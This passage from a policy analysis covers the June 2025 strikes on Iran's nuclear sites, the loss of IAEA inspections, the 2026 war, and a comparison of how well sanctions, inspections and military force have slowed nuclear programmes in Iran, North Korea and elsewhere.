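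Sabotage also drove the work underground. By late 2020 Iran was digging into a mountain near Natanz to replace the ruined assembly hall, according to satellite analysis in the Deccan Herald. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, a November 2025 satellite study by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, found no sign of attack after June 2025 on the tunnels there, which lie under a peak known as Pickaxe Mountain. The drone strike at Karaj destroyed an IAEA camera, and Iran refused for months to let the agency install new ones, which added to the gaps in the agency's centrifuge count.

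### The position on 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against and 11 abstentions, according to Murphy's *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (2025). The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), mostly concerns the old uranium traces that Iran had never fully explained. It cites the agency's conclusion that the three undeclared sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept leftover material or equipment at one of them until 2018.

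The Board also noted serious concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. It found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons, which is worrying but is not a finding that Iran was building a bomb. The Board put off deciding when to formally report to the UN Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

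Iran called the vote political and said the same day that it had ordered a new enrichment plant, according to Iran International. Iran gave the IAEA no details. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso think Iran meant to put the plant in its tunnels at Isfahan, but in November the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was. The design-reporting rule that Iran had renounced in 2007 would have required it to hand over plans for the plant.

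American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium quickly but disagreed about how soon it could have a bomb. According to a US assessment published in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, as of September 2024 Iran was not building a weapon but had put itself in a better position to do so. By February 2025 the two countries had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a faster, cruder design, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. American agencies still did not think Iran was making a weapon. They estimated that it would need one or two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Much of that gap exists because a device that merely explodes is easier to make than a warhead that fits on a missile.

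Israel attacked the next morning. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the aim was to "eliminate" Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Netanyahu presented no intelligence showing an imminent threat. Grossi said four days later that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel's better argument was about Iran's capability. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several bombs, and if it decided to build one, other governments might find out too late.

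### Twelve days of bombing

Israel's first targets included Natanz, missile launchers and senior commanders, and its attacks killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. It later hit Isfahan and the unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, which intercepted most of them with American help. The United States joined the attack on Iran on the night of 21 June. Two days later Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after warning Washington that they were coming, and Trump announced a ceasefire. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead, and about 30 people died in Israel.

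| Site | Israeli attacks | American attacks | Known or likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Repeated air strikes, including on the pilot enrichment plant above ground | Two 30,000-pound bombs on the underground hall | Pilot plant and power supply destroyed; hall probably badly damaged |
| Fordow | None that could reach the halls | Twelve 30,000-pound bombs | Ventilation shafts destroyed; halls probably badly damaged |
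| Isfahan | Air strikes on buildings above ground | Tomahawk cruise missiles from a submarine | Conversion and uranium metal plants destroyed; tunnel entrances hit, damage inside unknown |

The damage column follows Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, and AFP's *US strikes set back Iran nuclear program by up to two years* (2025) describes the American weapons. I calculated the figure of twelve bombs for Fordow by subtracting the two that hit Natanz from the fourteen that the White House said American aircraft had dropped.

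Outside estimates usually put Fordow's halls 80 to 90 metres underground, inside a mountain. The GBU-57, the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, reportedly goes through about 60 metres of earth before it explodes. Israel has neither this bomb nor an aircraft that could carry it, so it needed American help to finish its campaign. Davenport suspects that Netanyahu planned to draw the United States in.

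Since even the GBU-57 might not get through that much rock, the Americans aimed at two ventilation shafts that led down towards the halls. Centrifuges spin so fast that a violent shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck them without a direct hit. The IAEA therefore expected "very significant damage" at Fordow, though it had not seen inside.

The tunnels at Isfahan were an even harder target. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told senators that the United States had no weapon that could destroy them. The missiles fired at Isfahan may have been meant only to collapse the entrances and trap whatever was inside. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to "bury" the enriched uranium.

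### Months or years?

Within two weeks of the American strikes, officials' estimates of how long they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to many years. The lowest came from a leaked report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which the White House called "flat-out wrong", according to PBS News' *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back* (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that the CIA replied that a trusted source had supplied new evidence of severe damage. In May 2026, Reuters reported a later set of American estimates, which JNS (2026) summarises.

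| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | Late June 2025 | Delay of a few months; centrifuges largely intact |
| CIA | 25 June 2025 | Several key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Weapons capability set back "many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | Delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
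| Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso | November 2025 | Iran unable to enrich or make centrifuges in significant amounts |
| US intelligence, reported by Reuters | May 2026 | Nine to twelve months to a bomb, up from three to six before the strikes |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because they measure different things. Iran could need years to rebuild Natanz and Fordow and still be able to run a few surviving centrifuges within months. The CIA was talking about the rebuilding, and Grossi about the centrifuges. The Reuters figures measure a third thing, the time needed to build one bomb.

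The DIA was probably wrong about the centrifuges. It reported within days, with low confidence and without coordinating with other agencies, according to the legal journal Just Security. In September the IAEA reported signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. By November Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso could see almost no repair work at Natanz or Fordow. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, wrote in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid 2026). But she testified in person that Iran was trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor 2026).

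Trump's word "obliterated" fairly describes the large above-ground plants but not the whole programme. On the Reuters figures, the strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Because that time is counted from whenever Iran decides to build one, the extra warning can remain useful for years, even though six months seems little for such a large operation. In May 2026, after two more months of war, the estimate of the total time needed was still nine to twelve months.

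### Halls, spare parts and people

Bombing is most effective against large, fixed industrial plants. The conversion plant at Isfahan turned processed uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich, and Iran had built it with imported equipment that sanctions now forbid. Without a replacement, Iran cannot feed a large enrichment industry for long. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the location of the enriched uranium no longer mattered either, because Iran could not turn the gas into a bomb core after losing Isfahan's uranium metal plant. That may be true for a while, but a bomb needs less than 30 kilograms of metal, Iran had been making uranium metal since early 2021, and a small workshop is much easier to hide than a conversion plant.

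Spare centrifuges are a bigger problem. Nobody outside Iran knows how many it had built but not yet installed, and it had used such a reserve to recover from the attack of April 2021. In their 2021 report, Albright and colleagues estimated that a single cascade of 164 advanced centrifuges could provide about 870 units of separative work a year. Enriching 60% uranium to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 62 units, so one such cascade could do it in under four weeks. An air campaign could therefore destroy nearly all of Iran's centrifuges and still leave it a short breakout time, provided its roughly 440 kilograms of 60% uranium remained usable.

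Killing scientists deprives Iran of experience, particularly in weapons design, where few people have any, but the country keeps what it has learned from running centrifuges for two decades. Grossi said after the strikes that Iran still had the industrial and technological capacity to rebuild. Construction at one military site supports his view. An attack in the autumn of 2024 left Taleghan 2, a building linked to weapons research, in ruins. A year later Iran had nearly finished a new structure there, with a large chamber that might suit tests of high explosives.

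Iran recovered from earlier sabotage within months but left Natanz and Fordow in ruins after the June 2025 strikes. The strikes did far more damage, including to the factories that would have supplied replacements. Fear of another attack probably mattered too. Around the end of August, Iran spread at least 19 large cooling units across the Natanz site, apparently so that one raid could not destroy them all. If fear did hold Iran back, the delay depended partly on whether Israel and the United States were willing to bomb again.

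### The argument over self-defence

The UN Charter permits force when the Security Council authorises it or when a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The Council had not authorised the strikes, and the Board's non-compliance finding gave no member the right to enforce it. The only remaining legal basis was self-defence. Israel called the Iranian threat imminent and existential, and the United States told the Council it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

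Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if it is about to be attacked. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, is that the danger must leave "no moment for deliberation". Iran had no bomb and, according to American intelligence agencies, had not started to build one. It was also due to meet American negotiators within days. Supporters of the strikes reply that the test predates nuclear weapons, and that a small country cannot wait until a warhead is on a missile. They would instead ask whether this was the last good chance to act. But that standard would let a state bomb any rival it judged to have an enrichment plant and hostile intentions.

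Israel's better argument was that the war had already begun. The two countries had exchanged missile fire in April and October 2024, and Iran had long armed groups that attacked Israel. If those attacks were part of a continuing armed conflict, Israel did not have to show that a new one was imminent. Critics reply that the direct exchanges had stopped eight months earlier, and that force in self-defence must be necessary to stop the attacks in question. Iran's centrifuge plants had played no part in those attacks. This is a strong objection, and the strikes were probably unlawful. French president Emmanuel Macron said there was "no legality" in the American strikes, even though France shared the goal of keeping Iran from a bomb. Grossi told the Security Council that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. Pakistan, Russia and China also condemned the American action, but no court has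 ruled on it.

### Was it worth doing?

North Korea is the best argument for attacking Iran when Israel did. The United States chose not to bomb Yongbyon in 1994, and an attack now would risk a nuclear war. In June 2025 Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with, and Israel's defences stopped most of what it fired. Iran was also about to add another enrichment plant, perhaps in tunnels that no bomb could reach. On this view, waiting would only have made a later attack more dangerous.

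The weakness in this argument is that the strikes did not remove Iran's ability to try again. If bombing delays the program by only months, the strikes have to be repeated, and Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again within a year. Supporters can accept repeated strikes and still prefer them to an Iranian bomb, since Iran also loses money and equipment in each round. But this approach requires finding every new workshop in a country that has good reason to hide them.

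Critics also think the attack strengthened Iran's motive for building a weapon. American evidence indicated that Iran had not decided to make a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it, yet nobody had bombed North Korea, which had made dozens. Iranian politicians began to ask what the NPT was protecting them from, and parliament passed a law halting cooperation with the IAEA. Defenders of the strikes answer that Iran was already obstructing the inspectors, as the Board had just found. Iran was doing so at the old undeclared sites, but the IAEA was still measuring its declared uranium and had reported on the stock enriched to 60% less than two weeks before the war.

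The attack also interrupted negotiations. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation", while Trump suggested that Iran would now be more willing to accept American terms. Those terms still included an end to enrichment, which Iran had refused for twenty years. In July President Masoud Pezeshkian said a deal remained possible if Washington respected Iran's nuclear rights, but he asked how Iran could trust Trump.

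The strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program about as much as the 2015 deal had, or slightly less, and left inspectors without access. Supporters of the bombing can fairly reply that nobody was offering the 2015 terms in June 2025 and those limits were soon due to start expiring.

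## Iran after the strikes: lost inspections and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where Iran kept it. Israel attacked the next morning, and inspectors have not measured any of Iran's highly enriched uranium since.

Even before the strikes, inspectors saw less than they had under the 2015 deal. They had no short-notice access to undeclared places and no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges. But they visited the declared enrichment plants and measured their output. IAEA guidelines call for a check on highly enriched uranium every month, so inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had removed enough for a bomb.

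| What inspectors check | Early June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Regular measurements | None for 17 months |
| Natanz and Fordow | Regular visits | No visit since the June 2025 bombing |
| Centrifuge production | No monitoring since 2022 | No monitoring |
| Undeclared sites | No short-notice access since 2021 | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Visit planned for 13 June | Exact location unknown |
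| Bushehr power reactor | Regular visits | Last visit in mid-September |

Inspectors entered only one site in the autumn of 2026, Bushehr. It is the site least relevant to building a weapon, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

### Enough for about ten bombs

The IAEA puts Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium on the eve of the 2025 war at 440.9 kilograms. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium, so Iran had about ten and a half significant quantities. Grossi accordingly spoke of up to ten bombs in a 2025 interview, but added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

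The division assumes that all the uranium-235 ends up in bombs. A state in a hurry would leave its tails at 20% and use about 49 kilograms of 60% uranium per bomb. The stock would then yield nine bombs, with enough uranium-235 left in the tails for one more if the state later enriched them further. Enriching the uranium for the nine would take about 560 separative work units. One cascade of 164 advanced centrifuges could do that in about eight months at the rate Albright and colleagues estimated in 2021.

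The stock is also easy to move. In the chemical form that centrifuges use, it weighs about 650 kilograms without its containers, so a few vehicles could carry all of it. Some may be buried under rubble or spoiled, but Iran has not said what happened to the stock.

Much of it is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan that American bombs could not reach. In a report to the IAEA's Board on 13 November 2026, Grossi described regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked to take an inventory as soon as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). He also raised concern about an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that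 it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnels.

If they are right, Iran could move its uranium to the centrifuges without taking it outside, where a satellite might detect it. The Arms Control Association presumes this is the agency's concern. But no inspector has ever seen a centrifuge at the plant, which may be empty, and the vehicles could belong to repair crews.

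### Attempts to get the inspectors back

The law that Iran's parliament passed after the June 2025 strikes required the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy, to approve every inspection. Iran let inspectors return to undamaged sites, but before they visited the bombed ones, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks and write rules for inspecting bombed sites. No such rules exist, and Iran's safeguards agreement makes no exception for war damage.

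Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections could resume. Iran had warned that it would drop the agreement if UN sanctions returned, and they returned that month through snapback. In November the Board demanded a prompt account of the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the agreement over. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the threats against it. The IAEA could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching, though it had found no evidence of work on a weapon.

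### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held talks on Iran's nuclear programme in February. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, while the talks were still under way. The opening air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Khamenei's son Mojtaba later succeeded him. Trump called for the overthrow of the government and also cited the danger of an Iranian bomb. Earlier in February he had told Congress that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme, a claim his director of national intelligence contradicted in March.

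Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between Iran and Oman through which tankers leave the Gulf. A country can keep a strait closed even after its missiles run out, because a few mines and drones are enough to keep insurers and shipowners away.

The nuclear programme was a secondary target this time. The attackers bombed entrances at Natanz in early March, and on 27 March Israel hit the heavy water plant at Arak and a uranium ore processing plant at Ardakan. Netanyahu said on 1 April that Iran could no longer make nuclear weapons. Little supports that claim, since American intelligence still thought in May that Iran could build a weapon within a year. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, notes that neither the United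 States nor Israel has launched major strikes on the nuclear sites since June 2025.

Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. Talks in its capital, Islamabad, then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April but kept the blockade.

On 17 June the two governments published a memorandum of understanding to end the war. Accounts differ on whether they signed it that day or the next. Iran promised to dilute its enriched uranium and could sell oil again, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under accord with US* (2026). The United States promised to waive some sanctions and, after a final nuclear agreement, to help release a $300 billion reconstruction fund backed by countries in the region. Both sides agreed to lift their blockades and to negotiate the remaining terms within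 60 days.

Diluting uranium means mixing it with material that contains less uranium-235. If Iran mixed all 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium until it reached 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal, it would have about 8.8 tonnes. Enriching enough for a bomb would then take about 1,800 units of separative work instead of 62, so the same centrifuges would need about thirty times as long. However, Iran would hold more than forty times as much reactor-grade uranium as the 2015 deal allowed. Shipping the stock abroad would avoid that, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the uranium will not go to another country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

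The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a nuclear agreement, and no inspector has been able to confirm that Iran diluted anything.

That fighting continues, though it is much less intense than it was in March. In mid-November Iranian drones attacked an American radar site in Bahrain, and American aircraft hit a missile launch site on Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait. Tankers were still hitting mines or taking fire around the start of December. Iran's allies in Yemen, the Houthis, began an offensive there in September and attacked Saudi Arabia in October.

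### What the war has cost

The war has killed or wounded thousands of soldiers and civilians. On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, and Iranian counts of the dead rose from 108 to as many as 180. Israeli air strikes on Lebanon on 8 April, hours after the ceasefire began, killed at least 357 people. Israel and the United States said the ceasefire did not cover Lebanon, while the Pakistani mediators said it did.

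The US Department of Defense estimated in November that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war. The larger cost has come through oil, because closing the strait caused the biggest supply disruption in the history of the world market. A commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in December that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). That would be a drop of about 95%. The commander had reason to exaggerate, but fuel prices have risen worldwide. When the American blockade began, one analyst put Iran's own losses from it at $435 million a day.

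The war also hurt Trump's party, which lost control of Congress in November. "The reason we lost is the war," Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day. Trump accepted that the war had raised prices but said he would do it again.

### Where the talks stand in December

Vance had written to Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks on ending the war and on the nuclear programme. On 31 October Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need for a meeting yet. On 9 November Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that Trump was giving his clearest sign so far that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. Three days later Trump posted that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic work. One reason he gave was that the United States now had Iran's strait,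 though tankers were still waiting to use it.

Neither government has formally given up on talks, but no meeting is scheduled. On 5 December Araghchi said that Iran's plan to reopen the strait was still on offer and that the June memorandum could serve as a basis for negotiation. The next day he said that Iran did not trust the United States, and that Washington could either meet Iran's seven demands or take smaller steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He also said Iran was better prepared for war than last time.

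The Arms Control Association thinks Trump is unlikely to escalate because both parties in Congress would object, but the Jerusalem Post reported growing speculation about new strikes. Nobody is negotiating over the uranium itself.

### The argument over inspectors

In November, Iran gave the IAEA several reasons for keeping inspectors out. Trump was openly threatening its nuclear sites, and the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. The United States also sits on the IAEA's Board and would learn what inspectors found, and Iran saw no guarantee that American planners would not use those findings to choose targets. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the agency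 that it was firmly committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board on 19 November that Iran was "stonewalling". They pointed out that the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to a visit. Grossi had told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

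The law supports the Western governments. Iran is still a member of the NPT, and an attack by another country does not end Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran's claim that inspections are impracticable is also weak, because it let inspectors into Bushehr in September, a few days after its officials called routine inspections "irrational" in PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

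Iran's fear that inspections would help an attacker choose targets is harder to dismiss. A visit to Bushehr would reveal nothing new because its location is well known, but an inventory at Isfahan would show the Board, and therefore Washington, how much uranium is in each tunnel while the United States is still at war with Iran. Britain, France and Germany, three of the four governments complaining about the lost access, did not bomb the sites, but they can't promise how the United States would use the results. The agency has suggested a gradual return, which might help if inspectors began with the least sensitive places. It would not solve the problem of the 60% uranium, because the information that would reassure other governments would also be useful to an attacker.

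### Will Iran leave the treaty?

Within days of Israel's first strikes in June 2025, members of Iran's parliament began drafting a bill to leave the NPT. The versions ready by November 2026 still await the leadership's decision. Parliament cannot settle the matter alone, because the Guardian Council, a group of clerics and lawyers, must approve its laws, and the supreme leader and the Supreme National Security Council decide nuclear policy.

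Supporters of leaving the treaty argue that membership did nothing to protect Iran. Iran declared its enrichment plants as the treaty requires, and Israel and the United States bombed them. Khamenei, whose religious decree forbade nuclear weapons, died in the next war. Supporters contrast this with North Korea, which left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked.

But leaving the NPT would gain Iran little and could do it serious harm. Iran has already shut inspectors out of the places that matter while remaining a member. It bases its claimed right to enrich uranium on the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear energy, and it would lose that argument by leaving. Russia and China have defended Iran at the Security Council, but both are recognised nuclear powers under the NPT and don't want more of them. Article X also requires three months' notice, which would give Israel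 and the United States a reason to attack and time to prepare.

Iran's record since June 2025 is the best evidence of its intentions. Its main nuclear sites have been bombed, UN sanctions have returned, its leader has been killed and it has been through nine months of war. Iran could have cited any of these as the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires for withdrawal, but it still has not given notice. It seems to value the withdrawal bill mostly as a threat. Withdrawal therefore looks unlikely while some kind of deal is possible, but another large attack on the nuclear sites could change that quickly.

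### Less likely, or harder to detect?

There is a case that force has made an Iranian bomb less likely. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating and the factory that supplied them with uranium gas. American intelligence agencies think Iran would need about six months longer to build a bomb than it did before the strikes. Nearly eighteen months after the first strikes, no government has produced public evidence that Iran is assembling a weapon. Israeli and American intelligence also knew enough about Khamenei's movements to strike while he and other top officials were meeting. An Iranian leader who ordered a secret bomb would have to assume that Israel and the United States might find out and attack again.

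But force did not remove the 60% enriched uranium. Before June 2025, Iran would have had to divert it while inspectors were monitoring it. Now a small team could enrich it further in a tunnel, using centrifuges from a reserve that nobody has counted. If foreign intelligence agencies detected this, other governments would have to trust the word of countries at war with Iran. Trump's disputed claim in February that the programme had restarted will not make that easier. An IAEA finding carries more weight at the Security Council because the agency has no part in the war.

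The useful warning time is roughly the time Iran needs to build a bomb minus the time others take to notice. On the American estimates, Iran needed three to six months before the strikes, and monthly inspections would have revealed the missing uranium within about one, which left at least two to five months to respond. Iran now needs nine to twelve months, but nothing guarantees that anyone would notice. Intelligence agencies would have to miss the work for about seven months before the warning time was shorter than it had been with inspections. They could miss it for that long. Iran kept the Fordow plant secret for years, although Western agencies discovered it before Iran admitted to it in 2009. The calculation also favors the old arrangement, because inspectors had no access to undeclared workshops where Iran could have prepared the other parts of a bomb in advance.

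The threat of further bombing, which may have kept Iran from rebuilding, may also be losing some of its force. In 2026 Iran found that closing the strait could raise prices for American voters, and it watched them punish the party in power. Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that rebuilding is now less risky, or that a bomb is less necessary because the threat of closing the strait can deter attack without breaking the NPT. They have not said which lesson they draw.

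Force has probably made an Iranian arsenal less likely for the next few years, because an arsenal needs large plants and Iran has lost its own. It has done much less to prevent a first bomb or two, because the uranium for them already exists. Inspectors with access to the Isfahan tunnels would be best placed to detect such an attempt, and the agency says it could send them back at short notice.

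## What sanctions, inspections and force achieved

North Korea and Iran have between them faced almost every form of pressure short of a ground invasion. The results so far are:

| Country and instrument | Time gained | Main cost | What outsiders knew afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: inspections, 1992–94 | None directly | Its first notice of withdrawal | That it had lied, but not how much plutonium it had |
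| North Korea: Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | Eight years without new plutonium | Oil at up to $100 million or so a year; two unfinished reactors | That Yongbyon was frozen; little about enrichment |
| North Korea: UN sanctions, 2006–26 | None that anyone has shown | Exports down by over 90%; harm to civilians | Only what satellites and intelligence reveal, since 2009 |
| Iran: oil and bank sanctions, 2011–13 | None directly, but Iran began to bargain | Iran's oil revenue down by over a quarter | The state of its declared plants |
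| Iran: 2015 deal | Breakout time up from two or three months to about a year, until 2019 | Sanctions relief; acceptance of some enrichment | More than at any other time, from ore to centrifuge parts |
| Iran: American sanctions from 2018 | None that lasted | Loss of the 2015 limits | Less each year; no reliable centrifuge count |
| Iran: sabotage, 2009–21 | Weeks or months each time | Higher enrichment; work moved underground | Less, after Iran kept cameras out of Karaj |
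| Iran: strikes of June 2025 | About six months | Over 1,000 dead in Iran, about 30 in Israel | Not where the 60% uranium was |
| Iran: war of 2026 | Little beyond that | Thousands of casualties; $48.3 billion for the Pentagon; an oil crisis | Still nothing certain about the main sites |

The entries for time gained are not directly comparable, because some measure a halt in production and others measure how much longer a bomb would take to build. Even so, the two negotiated limits had the best results, and inspectors stayed in the country while each limit was in force. Both deals followed heavy pressure, so they did not come from goodwill alone.

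The table also leaves out every country that gave way to pressure early. A holdout is by definition a state on which pressure failed, so judging sanctions only by North Korea and Iran understates how often they work.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

Suppose twenty governments want a bomb, and fifteen of them depend on American trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions persuades those fifteen not to start, only the other five face sanctions. If all five continue their programmes, sanctions appear to have failed every time, even though the threat prevented fifteen of the twenty programmes.

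For *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller statistically analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new list of US sanctions cases over nuclear weapons work, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had not stopped weapons programmes already under way, but that states dependent on the United States had become less likely to start one. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

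The date matters because American threats had not been very believable before. In the 1970s Congress began passing laws that required penalties for countries caught seeking the bomb (Miller, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, CNAS, 2019).

A little algebra makes the argument clearer. Let *b* be the value a leader puts on having the bomb and *s* the harm that sanctions would do. Let *p* be the chance of suffering sanctions if the country builds a bomb, and *q* the chance of suffering them even if it does not. Building is worthwhile only if

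*b* > (*p* − *q*) · *s*.

Dependence on the United States raises *s*, and the new laws raised *p*. Take a leader for whom *b* is 50, *s* is 100 and *q* is zero. If the leader thinks *p* is 0.3, the expected harm is 30, which is less than *b*, so the leader starts a programme. If *p* turns out to be 0.9, the expected harm is 90 and the leader should stop. A leader with the same *b* whose country would lose only 20 would carry on even if *p* were 1. Sanctions should therefore stop a running programme mainly when the government misjudged the risk at the start, because a government that judged it correctly had already decided that the bomb was worth the expected harm.

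Other changes in the same decade must explain some of the decline. India's 1974 test led exporters to restrict nuclear sales, NPT membership grew quickly, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies, as Asterisk recounts. But export controls made a bomb harder for almost everyone to build, so they do not easily explain why dependence on Washington in particular began to matter. American protection also reduces a country's need for a bomb, but most of the alliances were decades old by then. Miller is probably right about the direction of the effect, though nobody can count the programmes that never started.

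Miller claims that sanctions do not stop nuclear programmes already under way, but he qualifies this in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), where he credits multilateral sanctions with helping to persuade South Africa, Libya, Iraq and Iran to end or limit their programmes.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Both governments started secret weapons programmes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they thought the American commitment to defend them was weakening. After the United States withdrew a division of troops from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee's government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger financing for its power reactors and put the alliance in doubt. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

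Taiwan took longer. It had a Canadian research reactor of the same general type as the one India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In 1976 and 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan to give up plutonium extraction and dismantle the laboratory for it. Taiwan secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

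In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller concluded that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan fits this description well, since it started its programme before the US sanctions laws of the 1970s. But its second attempt suggests that stopping a programme once does not guarantee that it stays stopped, and Washington might have missed that attempt without an informant.

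A threat works better on a state that depends on the government making it, partly because that government can act alone. The United States supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and South Korea's defence, and it could withdraw either without a Security Council vote. It could also promise firmer protection, which made a separate arsenal less necessary.

The United States traded little with North Korea or Iran and protected neither, so to put pressure on them it had to get other countries to stop trading with them. This worked better with Iran's customers than with China, on which North Korea depended.

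Dependence on a protector also does little to restrain a country if the protector has other priorities. Pakistan relied on American aid in the 1980s, but Washington wanted its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and largely tolerated its work on a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that the United States has not had to sanction a partner for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. South Korea's leaders might reasonably doubt that Washington would punish them for building a bomb now, when it needs their help against China.

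### What bombing did to other programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The evidence on peacetime raids is thin. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2012) counts only two, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

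The main attacks in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* had these results:

| Target | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | First raid failed; later bombing cost a few months of production; saboteurs sank a shipment |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iran | Minor damage |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Reactor destroyed |
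| Bushehr power reactor, Iran, from 1984 | Iraq | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Heavy damage to some; others missed or unknown |
| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq, 1993 | United States | One enrichment method badly set back |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Reactor wrecked; Syria bulldozed the remains |

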